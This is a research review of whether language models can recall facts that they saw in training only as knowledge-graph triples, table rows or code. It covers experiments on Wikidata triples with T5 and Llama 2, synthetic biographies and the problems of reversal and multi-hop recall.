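# Can language models answer questions about facts they saw only as triples, tables or code?

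## What it means to see a fact only in structured form

A large language model learns facts from its training text. Most of that text is prose, such as web pages, books and news. Some is structured data, which keeps facts in labelled slots, such as database exports, spreadsheets, the boxes beside encyclopedia articles and constants in computer programs. Many facts appear in both forms, but some appear in a given model's training data only as structured data. It isn't obvious that the model will correctly answer an ordinary question about such a fact.

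Developers sometimes try to keep a model from learning about a dangerous topic by deleting documents about it from the training data. A filter that catches only prose leaves behind copies of the same facts in tables, records and code. Those copies do little harm if the model can't use them to answer questions, but if it can, the filter is less effective than the developers think.

### One fact in six forms

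Suppose an architect called Ilse Marovec designed a lighthouse at a place called Tarnholt. Training data could contain this invented fact as a triple, a table row or code.

| Form | The fact in that form |
|---|---|
| Sentence | Ilse Marovec designed the Tarnholt Lighthouse. |
| Labelled triple | (Tarnholt Lighthouse, architect, Ilse Marovec) |
| Raw Wikidata statement | Q900000001 → P84 → Q900000002 |
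| Table row | `Tarnholt Lighthouse, 1931, 42, Ilse Marovec` |
| JSON record | `{"site_id": 4471, "height_m": 42, "architect": "Ilse Marovec"}` |
| Python constant | `TARNHOLT_ARCHITECT = "Ilse Marovec"` |

A triple is a fact written as a subject, a relation and an object. This one has both names but no verb, and the building comes first. The question "Who designed the Tarnholt Lighthouse?" expresses the relation with "designed", a word that isn't in the triple.

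The raw Wikidata statement drops far more. Wikidata is a free database of things and the relations between them, hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, with more than 123 million entries. Every item has a Q number and every relation a P number. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's data service, gives the example Q42 → P31 → Q5, meaning that Douglas Adams is an instance of a human. (In the table, P84 is Wikidata's real number for "architect" and the two Q numbers are made up.)

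A full Wikidata entry is a little more readable than that chain of codes. Wikimedia's format documentation shows the entry for New York City, which includes the city's name in several languages and a short English description, "largest city in New York and the United States of America". Dates, quantities and web addresses are also legible. But when a statement links the city to another item, both the relation and the item appear only as codes, so the country is given as P17, Q30. The entry for the Tarnholt Lighthouse would therefore contain the lighthouse's name but not "architect" or "Ilse Marovec", unless the description mentioned them. Those words are in two other entries, on other lines of the file, and a model would have to learn all three entries and connect them. Even the smallest step, matching codes to names, is uncertain enough that *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tests it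 separately, by giving models the name of a concept and asking for its identifier.

Developers who train on Wikidata may well replace its identifiers with names first. *Common Corpus* (2025), a paper on a large open collection of training text, describes turning "Q41309 — P:27 — Q171150" into "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". The result is still a labelled triple, without brackets or a verb.

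The table row doesn't name the relation. That wording appears only in a header, perhaps `name, built, height_m, architect`, and in a long file the header may be thousands of tokens earlier, outside the text the model sees at one time during training. The JSON record has "architect" right beside the value, but it identifies the lighthouse only by a number, 4471, and the lighthouse's name is in another record. The Python constant joins part of the name to the relation, in capitals, and a reader has to guess that TARNHOLT means a lighthouse and not a town hall.

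Turning any of these back into a sentence is called verbalisation. Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020) made the largest early attempt in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*. They trained a model to rewrite about 45 million triples from the English Wikidata as some 18 million sentences. From (Michelle Obama, height, +71 inch) it produced "Michelle Obama is 71 inches tall." Verbalisation can also add information that wasn't in the input. At an intermediate stage of training, the model received only the birth and death dates of Neff Maiava, a wrestler, and described him as an Albanian actor, because Wikipedia sentences of that kind usually give an occupation.

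The same project gives a rough idea of how many facts might never appear in prose. Agarwal and colleagues searched the opening section of each subject's Wikipedia article for sentences that mentioned the object of a triple, and found a match for about 35% of triples. The opening sections therefore seem to leave out most of what Wikidata holds, but certainly not all of the missing facts exist only in structured form, since later sections of the article or other websites may state them.

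### Memorising a fact and answering a question about it

Training a language model means making it better at predicting text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty at that position is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. Training nudges the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the total penalty falls. (Some models, such as Google's T5, learn to fill gaps in a passage instead. The point below holds for them too.)

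Training on the labelled triple raises the probability of "Ilse Marovec" after "Tarnholt Lighthouse, architect,". It doesn't directly raise the probability of that name after "Who designed the Tarnholt Lighthouse?", because that question never occurs in the training data. Any improvement on the question has to carry over from the triple, and whether it does depends on how the model has stored the fact.

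He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, named two kinds of recall. They trained models on strings such as "Subject: Palaeontological Museum, Munich. Relation: architect. Object:", with "Leonhard Romeis" as the correct continuation. Fixed-form recall is producing the fact when the prompt has the same layout as the training data. Free-form recall is producing it in answer to a natural-language question, such as "Who is the author of Binary?" for the triple (Binary, author, Michael Crichton).

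A model can have the first ability without the second. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, use Abraham Lincoln as their illustration. A model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right town, word for word as in his biography, and fail on "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?". They call reproducing the training text memorisation, and getting the fact out through a new question extraction. (Privacy researchers often use "extraction" for making a model reproduce its training text, which is nearly the opposite.)

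Free-form recall is a kind of closed-book question answering, a term introduced by Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. The model gets only the question and has to answer from its weights. Scores on such tests can understate what the model knows. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that their automatic scoring had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were. The others were correct but worded differently, were missing from the answer key, or belonged to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article behind them.

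### Reading a table is a separate ability

A table that a user pastes into the prompt is a different case, because the model only has to find the right row and copy out a cell, and the format matters much less. Agarwal and colleagues tested REALM, a model that looks up documents before it answers. With only Wikidata to search, it scored about as well with raw triples as with triples verbalised as sentences (21.1% against 22.6% on real Google queries, and 58.4% against 57.8% on fill-in-the-blank items). The sentences had a clearer advantage only when they were added to a collection of Wikipedia articles. These results show that a model can use a bare triple in its input, but they are no evidence that it could use one it saw earlier in training.

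Models can be better at answering from a passage than from memory, even when they were trained on that passage. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models called nanochat closed-book and then with a passage from their own training data. Every model was much more accurate with the passage, though the relative gain shrank as the models grew. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) deliberately separated the two abilities by training on anonymised text. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, closed-book accuracy on one benchmark fell from 34.7% to 3.9%. But on questions that came with a passage, such models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than ordinary models' confidence did. The drop in recall weakly suggests that models may also recall little from raw Wikidata statements, which use codes in place of most names.

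Experiments on reading need the reverse check, because a model might already know the facts it appears to look up. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) studies AI agents that search a database with tools. It therefore also tests the agent without tools, so that the agent must answer from its own knowledge.

### What a clean test needs

An experiment must meet five conditions to show whether a model can answer questions about facts it saw only in structured form, and few meet them all.

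1. The facts must be new to the model. A model trained on the web may have met the test question itself, and Allen-Zhu and Li point out that deleting the question from the data doesn't help much, since near-copies, French versions and garbled versions remain. Their solution was to invent 100,000 people. Invented facts can still be guessable, so Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, put each question about their fictional events to a strong model twice, once "blind" and once with the source document, and tested only on questions that it could not answer blind.

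2. The model must meet the facts in one format only. This is hard to arrange with real facts. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, wanted to know whether facts learned in English become available in Persian, and so had to clear them out of the Persian training data. Deleting every sentence that named both the subject and the object of a fact wasn't enough, as some signal survived. They also tried deleting every sentence that named the subject at all.

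3. The test questions must be about held-out facts, meaning facts that the model trained on but saw no questions about. Models often need practice questions to learn how to answer, and a practice question with its answer is itself a prose copy of the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li gave practice questions about half of their invented people and tested on the other half.

4. There must be a control model that had the same training, practice questions included, without the structured data. Otherwise lucky guesses look like knowledge.

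5. There should be a comparison model that learned the same facts from prose, with as many exposures (occurrences of each fact in training). A low score from the structured data means little if prose would have done no better with so small a model or so short a training run.

Guessing can account for much of a score. *CLADE* (2026) took facts from a medical database about which drugs go with which diseases, and asked a small model to pick the right disease out of five. When the drug's Wikipedia article didn't name the disease, the model was right 25.1% of the time. If it knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest with a one-in-five chance of being right, then k + (1 − k)/5 = 0.251, so k is about 6%. The model may not have learned even that 6% from structured data, because other prose may mention the same drug and disease.

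Oji and colleagues found that models looked much more knowledgeable when the wrong options in multiple-choice questions were random. If the subject is Iranian and the options are cities from around the world, a model can pick the Iranian city without any knowledge of the person. So they built a harder set in which the wrong options were other major Iranian cities. They also trained a control model on data from which they had removed a similar amount of text at random, keeping every sentence about the tested facts. This separates the effect of losing the facts from the effect of training on less text.

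A model may fail to answer a question about a fact it has learned. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, describe a model that completes "The capital of X is" correctly but fails after "Capital of X:". They call such different ways of asking for one fact request forms. The failure could mean that the model learned the fact only weakly, or that it learned the fact well but never learned to retrieve it through that form. Testing both fixed-form and free-form recall helps distinguish these cases. The distinction matters for a filter because a little more training may bring back a fact that the model holds but can't retrieve, but not one it never learned.

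*FictionalQA* shows how much these conditions can affect the results. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote 100 structured outlines of fictional events, listing people, places and other details, and from each outline generated documents in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. They then continued training existing models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. Models trained on the outlines memorised them almost perfectly but improved less on multiple-choice questions about the events than models trained on the documents. A control trained only on web text did not improve.

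This may be good evidence that models can't answer questions about facts they saw only in structured form, but layout wasn't the only difference between the outlines and the documents. There were far fewer outlines, so the models went through them many more times, and they saw each event in only one wording, while the documents gave several. Scores also rose on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, so part of the improvement came from learning the general style of the fiction rather than particular facts.

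## Wikidata triples in T5 and Llama 2

Two research groups have tested whether models can use facts from triples by training them on tens of millions of Wikidata triples and then asking them questions. One group used Google's T5 in 2022, and the other used T5 and Meta's Llama 2 in 2024. Both found that the triples helped, but the measured gains ranged from almost nothing to nearly 50 percentage points, and the largest gain came from the smallest set of triples.

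### The same facts as triples and as sentences

In *SKILL*, Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) started with three T5 models that Google had already trained on C4, a large collection of web text. The base, large and XXL models have roughly 250 million, 800 million and 11 billion parameters. They trained each model further on a mixture of half C4 and half labelled Wikidata triples (35.7 million triples in all). They included C4 so that the models wouldn't lose their command of ordinary language.

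T5 learns by filling gaps, so each training example was a triple with either its subject or its object blanked out, never its relation, and the model had to restore the missing part. Given "Pulp Fiction, award received" and a gap, it had to produce "Palme d'Or".

To compare triples with sentences, they trained other copies of the models on KELM, a corpus that Agarwal and colleagues had made by turning Wikidata triples into sentences. The triples and sentences came from the same snapshot of Wikidata, so both sets of models were trained on the same facts. In the sentences, too, the gap replaced a subject or an object, such as "Palme d'Or" in a sentence about Quentin Tarantino winning it. Many sentences combine several triples, so in the same number of training steps the base and large models went through all the triples about 7 times or all the sentences about 16 times.

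A further set of copies, the controls, had extra training on C4 alone, as much of it as the others had had. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on practice questions, meaning that they trained it a little more on a specialised set of examples, and tested it closed-book on other questions from the same collection. An answer counted only if it matched the expected one exactly. These are the scores of the XXL model, in per cent:

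| Test questions | Original model | More web text only | Web text and triples | Web text and sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 45.02 | 44.14 | 47.25 | 45.90 |
| WikiHop | 24.80 | 22.23 | 27.65 | 26.26 |
| TriviaQA, selected | 53.10 | 52.19 | 54.18 | 54.21 |
| Natural Questions, selected | 43.72 | 40.26 | 44.37 | 44.16 |

FreebaseQA and WikiHop suit the purpose best, because Wikidata can answer most of their questions. FreebaseQA consists of trivia questions matched to triples in Freebase, an older database whose contents have largely moved into Wikidata, and WikiHop's questions were generated from Wikidata triples. For the other two rows, Moiseev and colleagues selected questions from larger collections, keeping those for which some Wikidata triple linked the answer to something named in the question. They found no significant improvement on the full collections, which is unsurprising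 because these include questions that no Wikidata triple would help answer, such as who joked during a microphone test in 1984 that he had outlawed Russia.

Compared with the control, the triples added 3.1 points on FreebaseQA and 5.4 on WikiHop. Part of that difference arose because training on more web text made the XXL control worse, perhaps because the model had already been trained on C4. Compared with the original model, the gains were only 2.2 and 2.9 points. The FreebaseQA test has about 4,000 questions, so chance can easily move a score by 0.8 points in either direction. The gain from the triples is probably real, but their 1.35-point lead over sentences may well be due to chance.

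The smaller models gained less from the triples. On FreebaseQA, the large model scored 35.29% with the triples and 34.01% in its control, while the base model scored 28.38% with them and 28.33% in its control. Moiseev and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that still larger models would benefit more, though the weak XXL control exaggerates the trend.

They also concluded that triples teach a model facts as well as natural language does, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Neither format changed the scores much, and two methods that each teach very little will get similar scores. The XXL model trained for a fifth as many steps as the others. If its batches were the same size, it was trained on each triple only once or twice. KELM is also unusual as natural language, because a program generated it and worded most facts in only one way. Still, the results give some reason to doubt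 that triples are much worse than sentences like KELM's.

Moiseev and colleagues did not report fixed-form recall, so we also can't tell from the scores whether the models never memorised a fact or memorised it but couldn't retrieve it.

### A graph small enough to memorise

Their second experiment avoids most of these problems. It uses WikiMovies, a film database with only 134,741 triples, few enough for T5-large to memorise. The researchers trained the model on the triples for about 380 passes, then fine-tuned it on MetaQA, a set of questions built from the same database. On one-hop questions, which need a single triple (for example, "What films does Paresh Rawal appear in?"), the original model scored 24.5%, the web-text control 23.53% and the model trained on triples 71.47%.

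The 48-point gap is too large for chance or a weak control to explain. The gain equals 63% of the questions the control got wrong, compared with under 6% for the XXL model on FreebaseQA.

T5's web training data must have covered many of these films, but that matters much less here than it does for Wikidata as a whole. The control was trained on the same web pages and the same 96,106 questions, and it answered only about 24% of the test questions correctly. That score includes whatever came from the web pages, the practice questions and lucky guesses. One could still object that the web pages had left weak traces of the other facts, and that the triples only strengthened them.

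Saxena, Kochsiek and Gemulla (2022) partly answer that objection in *Sequence-to-Sequence Knowledge Graph Completion and Question Answering*. Their model, KGT5, has the design of the smallest T5 but started from random weights, so it had no earlier training on prose. They trained it first on triples in the form "predict tail: barack obama | born in", with the answer "united states", and on the same triples in reverse. Then they trained it to answer questions, with more triples mixed in. Trained on a random half of the film database, it answered 73.1% of one-hop questions correctly. So a model can answer questions about a film without having been trained on prose about it.

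KGT5 can't have recalled all of that 73.1% from the triples, because a perfect search of the half-database would have answered only 67.7% of the questions. It must have guessed some of the other answers or learned them from the training questions. Saxena and colleagues count 184,884 question-and-answer pairs in the one-hop training set, which is more than the number of triples in the full database. Many of the tested facts had therefore probably appeared in training as questions asked in the other direction. For example, a model might be trained on a question about which films a director made, then tested on who directed one of them.

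This means that MetaQA doesn't strictly test held-out facts, for T5 or for KGT5. That hardly affects the conclusion for T5, because the control was trained on the same pairs and gained little from them. KGT5 has no such control on MetaQA. On WebQuestionsSP, another question set, KGT5 scored 56.1% after training on a full database, against 31.3% for an ordinary T5-small trained on web text and the same questions. But KGT5 had help there from a program that favoured answers close to the question's subject in the database, which added about three points in a version trained on half the data.

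The wording of the questions is a more serious limitation. The one-hop practice set has only 161 distinct wordings, each with more than a thousand question-and-answer pairs on average, and the test set uses the same kind of template. T5's 71% is therefore its accuracy on familiar wordings with new names, and it may have been much less accurate on a question a film fan would type.

Repetition is probably the main reason the small database worked so well. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on a table of companies and found that they memorised almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes over the data. They estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, which they counted as about 15 billion triples, would take a trillion-parameter model and 100 passes. Larger models that have already read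 a lot of text seem to need far fewer passes, as the work on Llama 2 shows.

### Forty-six million triples in Llama 2

He et al. wanted models to memorise as much of Wikidata as possible. They removed web addresses, images, coordinates and every subject without a Wikipedia page. If a subject and relation had several objects, they kept one at random. That left 46 million triples about 10.5 million entities. Over 4 million of these entities occurred only once or twice. They trained two sizes of T5 and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 to produce the object of a triple from its subject and relation.

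Going through the whole set again and again would waste time on triples that the model already knew. He and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which concentrates on the hard ones:

1. Give every triple the same very large weight, 1,000,000.
2. Draw 30% of the triples at random, with each triple's chance proportional to its weight.
3. Let the model predict the object of each drawn triple, and compute the penalty, which is −log p added up over the tokens of the correct object.
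4. Replace the triple's weight with this penalty, and adjust the model to reduce the penalty.
5. Go back to step 2.

The penalties are far smaller than a million, so nearly every triple is used once before any is used again. After that, triples the model predicts easily rarely come up. In a trial on 426,000 triples, T5-base reached about 95% accuracy after some 32,000 steps, compared with 50,000 in ordinary training. Each round covers only 30% of the triples, so the Llama models' maximum of 20 rounds gives an average of about six exposures per triple, with more for those that are harder to predict.

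The models could then recall many of the triples when queried in a fixed form. On a random sample of 10,000 training triples, Llama 2 13B reached an F1 score of 81.64% and T5-large 63.07%. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, so answering "Leonhard" instead of "Leonhard Romeis" would score 67%. All the models did better on common people, places and relations than on rare ones, such as a government department's external auditor. The larger Llama model did little better than the smaller one on the rare triples.

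To test free-form recall, He and colleagues used PopQA, an existing set of about 14,000 questions written from Wikidata triples, many on obscure subjects. They saved copies of each model at several stages of triple training, including one from before it began, then fine-tuned each copy on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The copies trained on triples did clearly better than those that were not, although the paper plots these scores as curves without giving the numbers. In general, the more of the PopQA triples a model could complete in fixed form, the better it answered the questions.

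Better guessing can't easily explain this last pattern. Training on triples does improve guessing. He and colleagues also asked about 350 facts missing from Wikidata, such as the headquarters of Tidö Castle in Sweden, and the trained models did somewhat better on those too. But that improvement did not keep growing as the models memorised more triples, whereas the PopQA scores generally did. Part of the gain on PopQA was therefore probably recall of the triples themselves.

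PopQA also tests held-out facts more strictly than MetaQA, because each question comes from its own triple and the researchers split the questions at random. But He and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on sentences, so they can't show whether prose would have worked better.

### Gaps that newer work has not filled

Both groups used facts that might have been in the models' earlier training data. Every subject in the 46 million triples had a Wikipedia page, and Llama 2 had probably been trained on a lot of Wikipedia. Training on triples could have helped it recall some PopQA answers from that prose. *Novel-WD* (2024) tries to avoid this problem by collecting triples recently added to Wikidata, but newly added triples can still state old facts. One of its 338 items asks about the spouse of Frances Allen, a computer scientist born in 1932, whose marriage wasn't recent. *Novel-WD* also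 trains models on a sentence made from each triple, so it can't replace the experiments on bare triples.

All of these experiments used triples with readable names for the relations, subjects and objects. We therefore can't tell from the results how much a model would learn from Wikidata's raw codes, or whether relations need meaningful names. Most of the models were also trained on the facts before they were trained on questions, and the order may matter.

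A model can answer questions about facts it learned from readable triples if it has seen the triples often enough and has been trained on similarly worded questions about other facts. The film database results support this well, and the PopQA results support it moderately. It is much less certain that models learn facts as well from triples as from prose.

These results also come from old models. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and none had training comparable to that of 2026 models. Researchers working on knowledge graphs have since mostly studied other questions. In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) turned Wikidata triples into natural language before using them and tested on triples held out of training, so their scores measure generalisation, not recall.

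Klila, Souihi and colleagues (2026) came closer to training on bare triples in *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*. They took 34 million relations from a large medical database and joined the parts of each into a fragment like "Autoimmune diseases cause of Autoimmune opsoclonus myoclonus". They added definitions in ordinary prose and trained two older gap-filling models on the result, the general-purpose BERT and the medical BioBERT. On BioASQ, a set of medical questions, BERT's score rose from 66.57% to 71.57%, while BioBERT's fell from 79.71% to 75.57%.

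These figures don't measure recall either. The BioASQ test has 140 questions with two possible answers each, so five points amount to seven questions. Klila and colleagues did not check whether the questions covered facts in the training fragments, and the models might have learned something useful from the definitions.

### How much practice a new wording takes

All the successes so far involved practice questions, usually tens of thousands of them. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, Heinzerling and Inui (2020) tested models with no practice questions and then with a few. They used template sentences instead of triples, so their study is a good check on whether the triple format is the problem.

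They trained RoBERTa, a small gap-filling model, on 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O", where S is a person and O a place. A model could cheat on these by simply associating each person with one place. To prevent that, they added 100,000 statements of the form "S died in O", so that most people had two places and the model had to pay attention to the verb. It memorised 98% of the statements. Then they asked for the birthplaces in other ways:

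| How they asked for the birthplace | Correct without practice |
|---|---|
| In the trained wording | 98% |
| With an ellipsis added | 95% |
| With an exclamation mark added | 90% |
| "S, who is from O" | 35% |
| As a question | 32% |
| "S is from O" | 20% |
| In the remaining, less similar wordings | 3% to 13% |

An exclamation mark alone lowered accuracy by eight points. In general, the more the model's representation of the new wording differed from that of the original, the lower its accuracy (correlation −0.68). A model that has memorised a complete English sentence can therefore fail two times out of three when asked for the same fact in a question, so poor free-form recall isn't peculiar to triples.

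A little extra training fixed this. With wordings close to the original, 5 to 50 examples were enough for good recall of the other birthplaces, while more distant wordings took up to 500. But this depended on RoBERTa's pretraining on a lot of ordinary text. A copy that started from random weights did much worse, and still scored between 1% and 4% on the most distant wordings after 500 examples.

KGT5, which also had no pretraining, did very well on MetaQA, probably because it was trained on well over 100,000 question-answer pairs with only a few wordings. Pretraining seems to let a model connect a new wording to a fact it has stored, while a model without it has to learn each connection from examples.

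### Questions that need two facts, or one fact backwards

Training on triples helped much less when a question needed more than one of them. On MetaQA's two-hop questions, such as "Who are the directors of the films written by Laura Kerr?", T5-large scored 33.57% after training on the film triples, compared with 32.78% for the control. On three-hop questions, it scored 43.41%, compared with 39.66% for the control and 42.31% for the original model.

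The model seems not to have been chaining the facts at all. If it had looked up each fact with 71% accuracy and used the first to find the second, it would have answered about 50% (0.71 × 0.71) of two-hop questions correctly, so errors adding up across the two steps don't explain its lower score.

Many three-hop questions are easy to guess, which may explain why the harder questions got higher scores. Saxena and colleagues report KGT5's results by question type. When the answer to a three-hop question was a language, KGT5 was right 74% to 85% of the time, although a perfect search of its training triples would have found the answer in only 17% to 29% of cases. A model can presumably get most of these questions right by answering "English".

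He and colleagues tested a simpler kind of chaining. They picked 1,200 cases in which two training triples together imply a third that was missing from the training data. For example, the model should be able to infer a person's country of birth from their place of birth and the country that place is in. Training on triples improved the scores up to a point, after which memorising more facts did not help.

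Newer evidence suggests that the triple format isn't the cause here either. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts written as plain questions and answers. The models recalled at most 6% of the facts before training and at least 97% afterward. But they correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required chaining two of the facts, such as which drug targets the genes that an embryo expresses.

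A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each building on the one before. Dai and colleagues then copied a model's internal representation of the question's subject from one layer into another and let the model continue from there. With the best choice of layers, chaining accuracy rose by a factor of 2 to 6. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the biomedical facts, it rose from 12% to 50%. These results are an upper limit because the researchers chose the layers by seeing which worked. Still, the procedure added no information from outside the model, so the missing information must already have been there. They hypothesize that training tends to store a new fact in layers where the part of the model that does the reasoning can't use it.

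T5 and Llama 2 had to answer immediately. Current models usually write out intermediate steps first, which can turn a two-hop question into two one-hop questions. Chaining is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it was in 2022. However, Dai and colleagues found that prompting their small models to reason step by step helped much less than moving the representations.

He and colleagues also tested whether the models could reverse a fact. They took 1,050 triples whose reverse was not in the training data and asked the models for the subject. For example, a model that had trained on a country and its capital had to say which country the city was the capital of. As training went on, the models kept improving on the original triples but barely improved on the reversed ones. The reversed prompts used the familiar triple layout, so unfamiliar wording can't be the cause.

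The training method is a more likely cause. He et al. always had the model predict the object, so it was never trained to produce a subject. Moiseev et al. hid either the subject or the object, and Saxena et al. trained on every triple in both directions. Their model, KGT5, could answer in both directions, naming a film for a given actor with 95% accuracy and an actor for a given film with 77%.

The same thing happens with prose. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) compares small models trained on Wikipedia text and tested on relations forwards and backwards. A model trained to fill gaps in text did better on the backward questions than one trained to predict the next token, but worse on the forward questions. Llama 2, like most chat models, was trained to predict the next token.

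Lu and colleagues found that even a model trained on facts in both directions seems to store them separately. They trained a small model to give a company's legal representative, among other details, and to name the company from the representative. It memorised less than half the share of facts it did when trained in one direction alone, and did no better than a model that learned the reverse of an unrelated set of facts. If the two directions had shared storage, learning the second should have been easier.

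When a model has seen a fact only as a triple, the order of the triple may determine which questions it can answer. A model trained left to right on (Tarnholt Lighthouse, architect, Ilse Marovec) might well answer who designed the lighthouse but fail to answer what Ilse Marovec designed.

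## Synthetic biographies: the effect of repetition and varied wording

The models in the Wikidata experiments had probably already read many of the facts in prose, and nobody knows how often or in how many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided both problems by training models on biographies of invented people. Their training data was all prose, so their results don't bear directly on triples or tables. But some of it gave the same six facts about every person in the same order, almost like a database record. Models memorised this text nearly perfectly but failed most questions about it.

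### The same facts in one text or five

Each of the 100,000 people has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, subject studied, employer and city of work. A program chose the first five at random and independently, so a model can't work one out from another or from general knowledge. The city of work is the exception, because it is always where the employer has its headquarters. (A model that always answers "New York" gets that one right 13.7% of the time.)

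A biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, and each sentence follows one of about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and continues with "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ". The name appears only in the first sentence, and later sentences use "he", "she" or "they".

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on biographies alone, with about 540 exposures to each person. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

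| What the model read about each person | Held-out questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Every model had the same amount of training, so a model given five biographies per person saw each biography about 108 times, while a model given one saw it about 540 times. The improvement therefore comes from variety, not extra exposures.

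Much of the 9.7% comes from the date of birth, which always came right after the name in the standard order. The model gave the date correctly for 33% of people and averaged about 5% on the other five attributes. A single shuffle presumably lowered accuracy because the date of birth then came right after the name for only some people.

Repeating a single text more often didn't solve the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li showed a 682-million-parameter model every biography 1,350 times, and it still answered almost none of the held-out questions. Yet when it read a biography, it predicted the start of each attribute with over 99% accuracy, and after fine-tuning it answered the practice questions almost perfectly. Forgetting during fine-tuning wasn't the main cause, since a method that leaves nearly all the weights unchanged raised the held-out score only slightly.

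The model also had enough capacity to store the biographies. In a 2024 follow-up, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store. A person's attributes, including a randomly assigned pronoun, can take about 212 trillion combinations (roughly 2^47.6), so storing them takes about 47.6 bits per person. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each person, and about 1 bit after 100. Even at the lower rate, the 124-million-parameter model could store about 20 times as much as the 100,000 people required.

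Varying the wording doesn't use extra capacity. Models trained on one fixed biography per person stored slightly less information than models that saw a new wording every time. Allen-Zhu and Li think the first group wasted some capacity memorising sentence structures. This difference in storage was tiny compared with the difference in how well the models could use what they stored, since a model trained on fixed biographies can answer almost no questions about them.

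One dataset in the follow-up looks a lot like a database. Its sentences all follow one template, "Anya Briar Forger's ID 7 is" followed by a random code. Models also stored about 2 bits of this data per parameter. In a 2025 paper, Allen-Zhu cites such evidence to argue that capacity doesn't depend heavily on the format of the knowledge. So a model can probably store a table about as efficiently as prose, but the biographies show that a model can store facts without being able to answer questions about them.

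### What the model attaches a fact to

To find out what had gone wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are very simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a model's internal state. They froze almost all of the model and fed it a biography. At the position just before each of the six attributes, they trained probes to predict all six. If a probe can predict the employer just before the first attribute, when the model has read little more than the name, then the model has linked the employer to the person.

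When the model was trained on one biography per person, in the standard order, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time at the early points tested in the text, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to over 99% just before the employer's name. When the model was trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes for all six attributes were close to 100% accurate from the first point tested.

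The first model seems to have learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT and studied communications works at Meta" rather than "Anya Briar Forger works at Meta". That works well for predicting the next word of a biography that never changes, but it doesn't help answer a question that contains only the name.

Another possible reading is that the model used the exact phrase before the employer as its cue, rather than the earlier attributes, because each person's biography had its own combination of templates. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that facts may be stored in such phrases. But they also built a dataset in which the sentences came in three pairs, and the order of the pairs varied while the order within each pair stayed fixed. For example, the university always came before the subject studied. The probe for the subject did much better once the university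 had appeared, which is fairly direct evidence that the model relied on whichever attribute consistently came first.

In a second kind of probe, the model's only input was a name. Across the datasets, this probe's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. When the probe couldn't predict an attribute from the name, fine-tuning on questions couldn't teach the model to retrieve it either.

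This makes the failure seem worse than the one Heinzerling and Inui found, which a little practice usually fixed. All their statements contained the person's name, so the practice examples had to teach the model to recognize a new way of being asked for the fact, but didn't have to change where the model stored it.

### Rows and triples

None of these experiments trained a model on a table row or a triple, so applying the results to structured data is an inference. I think a natural one would start with how often the name appears and what comes between it and the answer.

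A table row gives the name once, then lists values in the same order as every other row. In `Tarnholt Lighthouse, 1931, 42, Ilse Marovec`, the architect comes after 1931 and 42. Few lighthouses share both numbers, so the model can learn to predict "Ilse Marovec" from them and largely ignore the name. But the question "Who designed Tarnholt Lighthouse?" contains neither number. If rows behave like the fixed biographies, the value right after the name should be the easiest to recall, and repeating the file should help very little. Copies of the table with the columns in different orders might help a lot more.

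A triple restates its subject each time. In (Tarnholt Lighthouse, architect, Ilse Marovec), only the relation stands between the name and the answer, and if the triple is a training example of its own, the model has nothing else to lean on. The probes give some support for expecting this to help. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced every pronoun in the fixed biographies with the person's full name, the early probes for the employer rose from about 2% to more than 50%. With a second wording as well, they rose above 98%. (These probes predict only the first token of the employer's name.)

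T5's 71% on the film database is consistent with these results. Moiseev and colleagues taught it the triples before the questions, the same order that failed with fixed biographies, but they trained it on one triple at a time.

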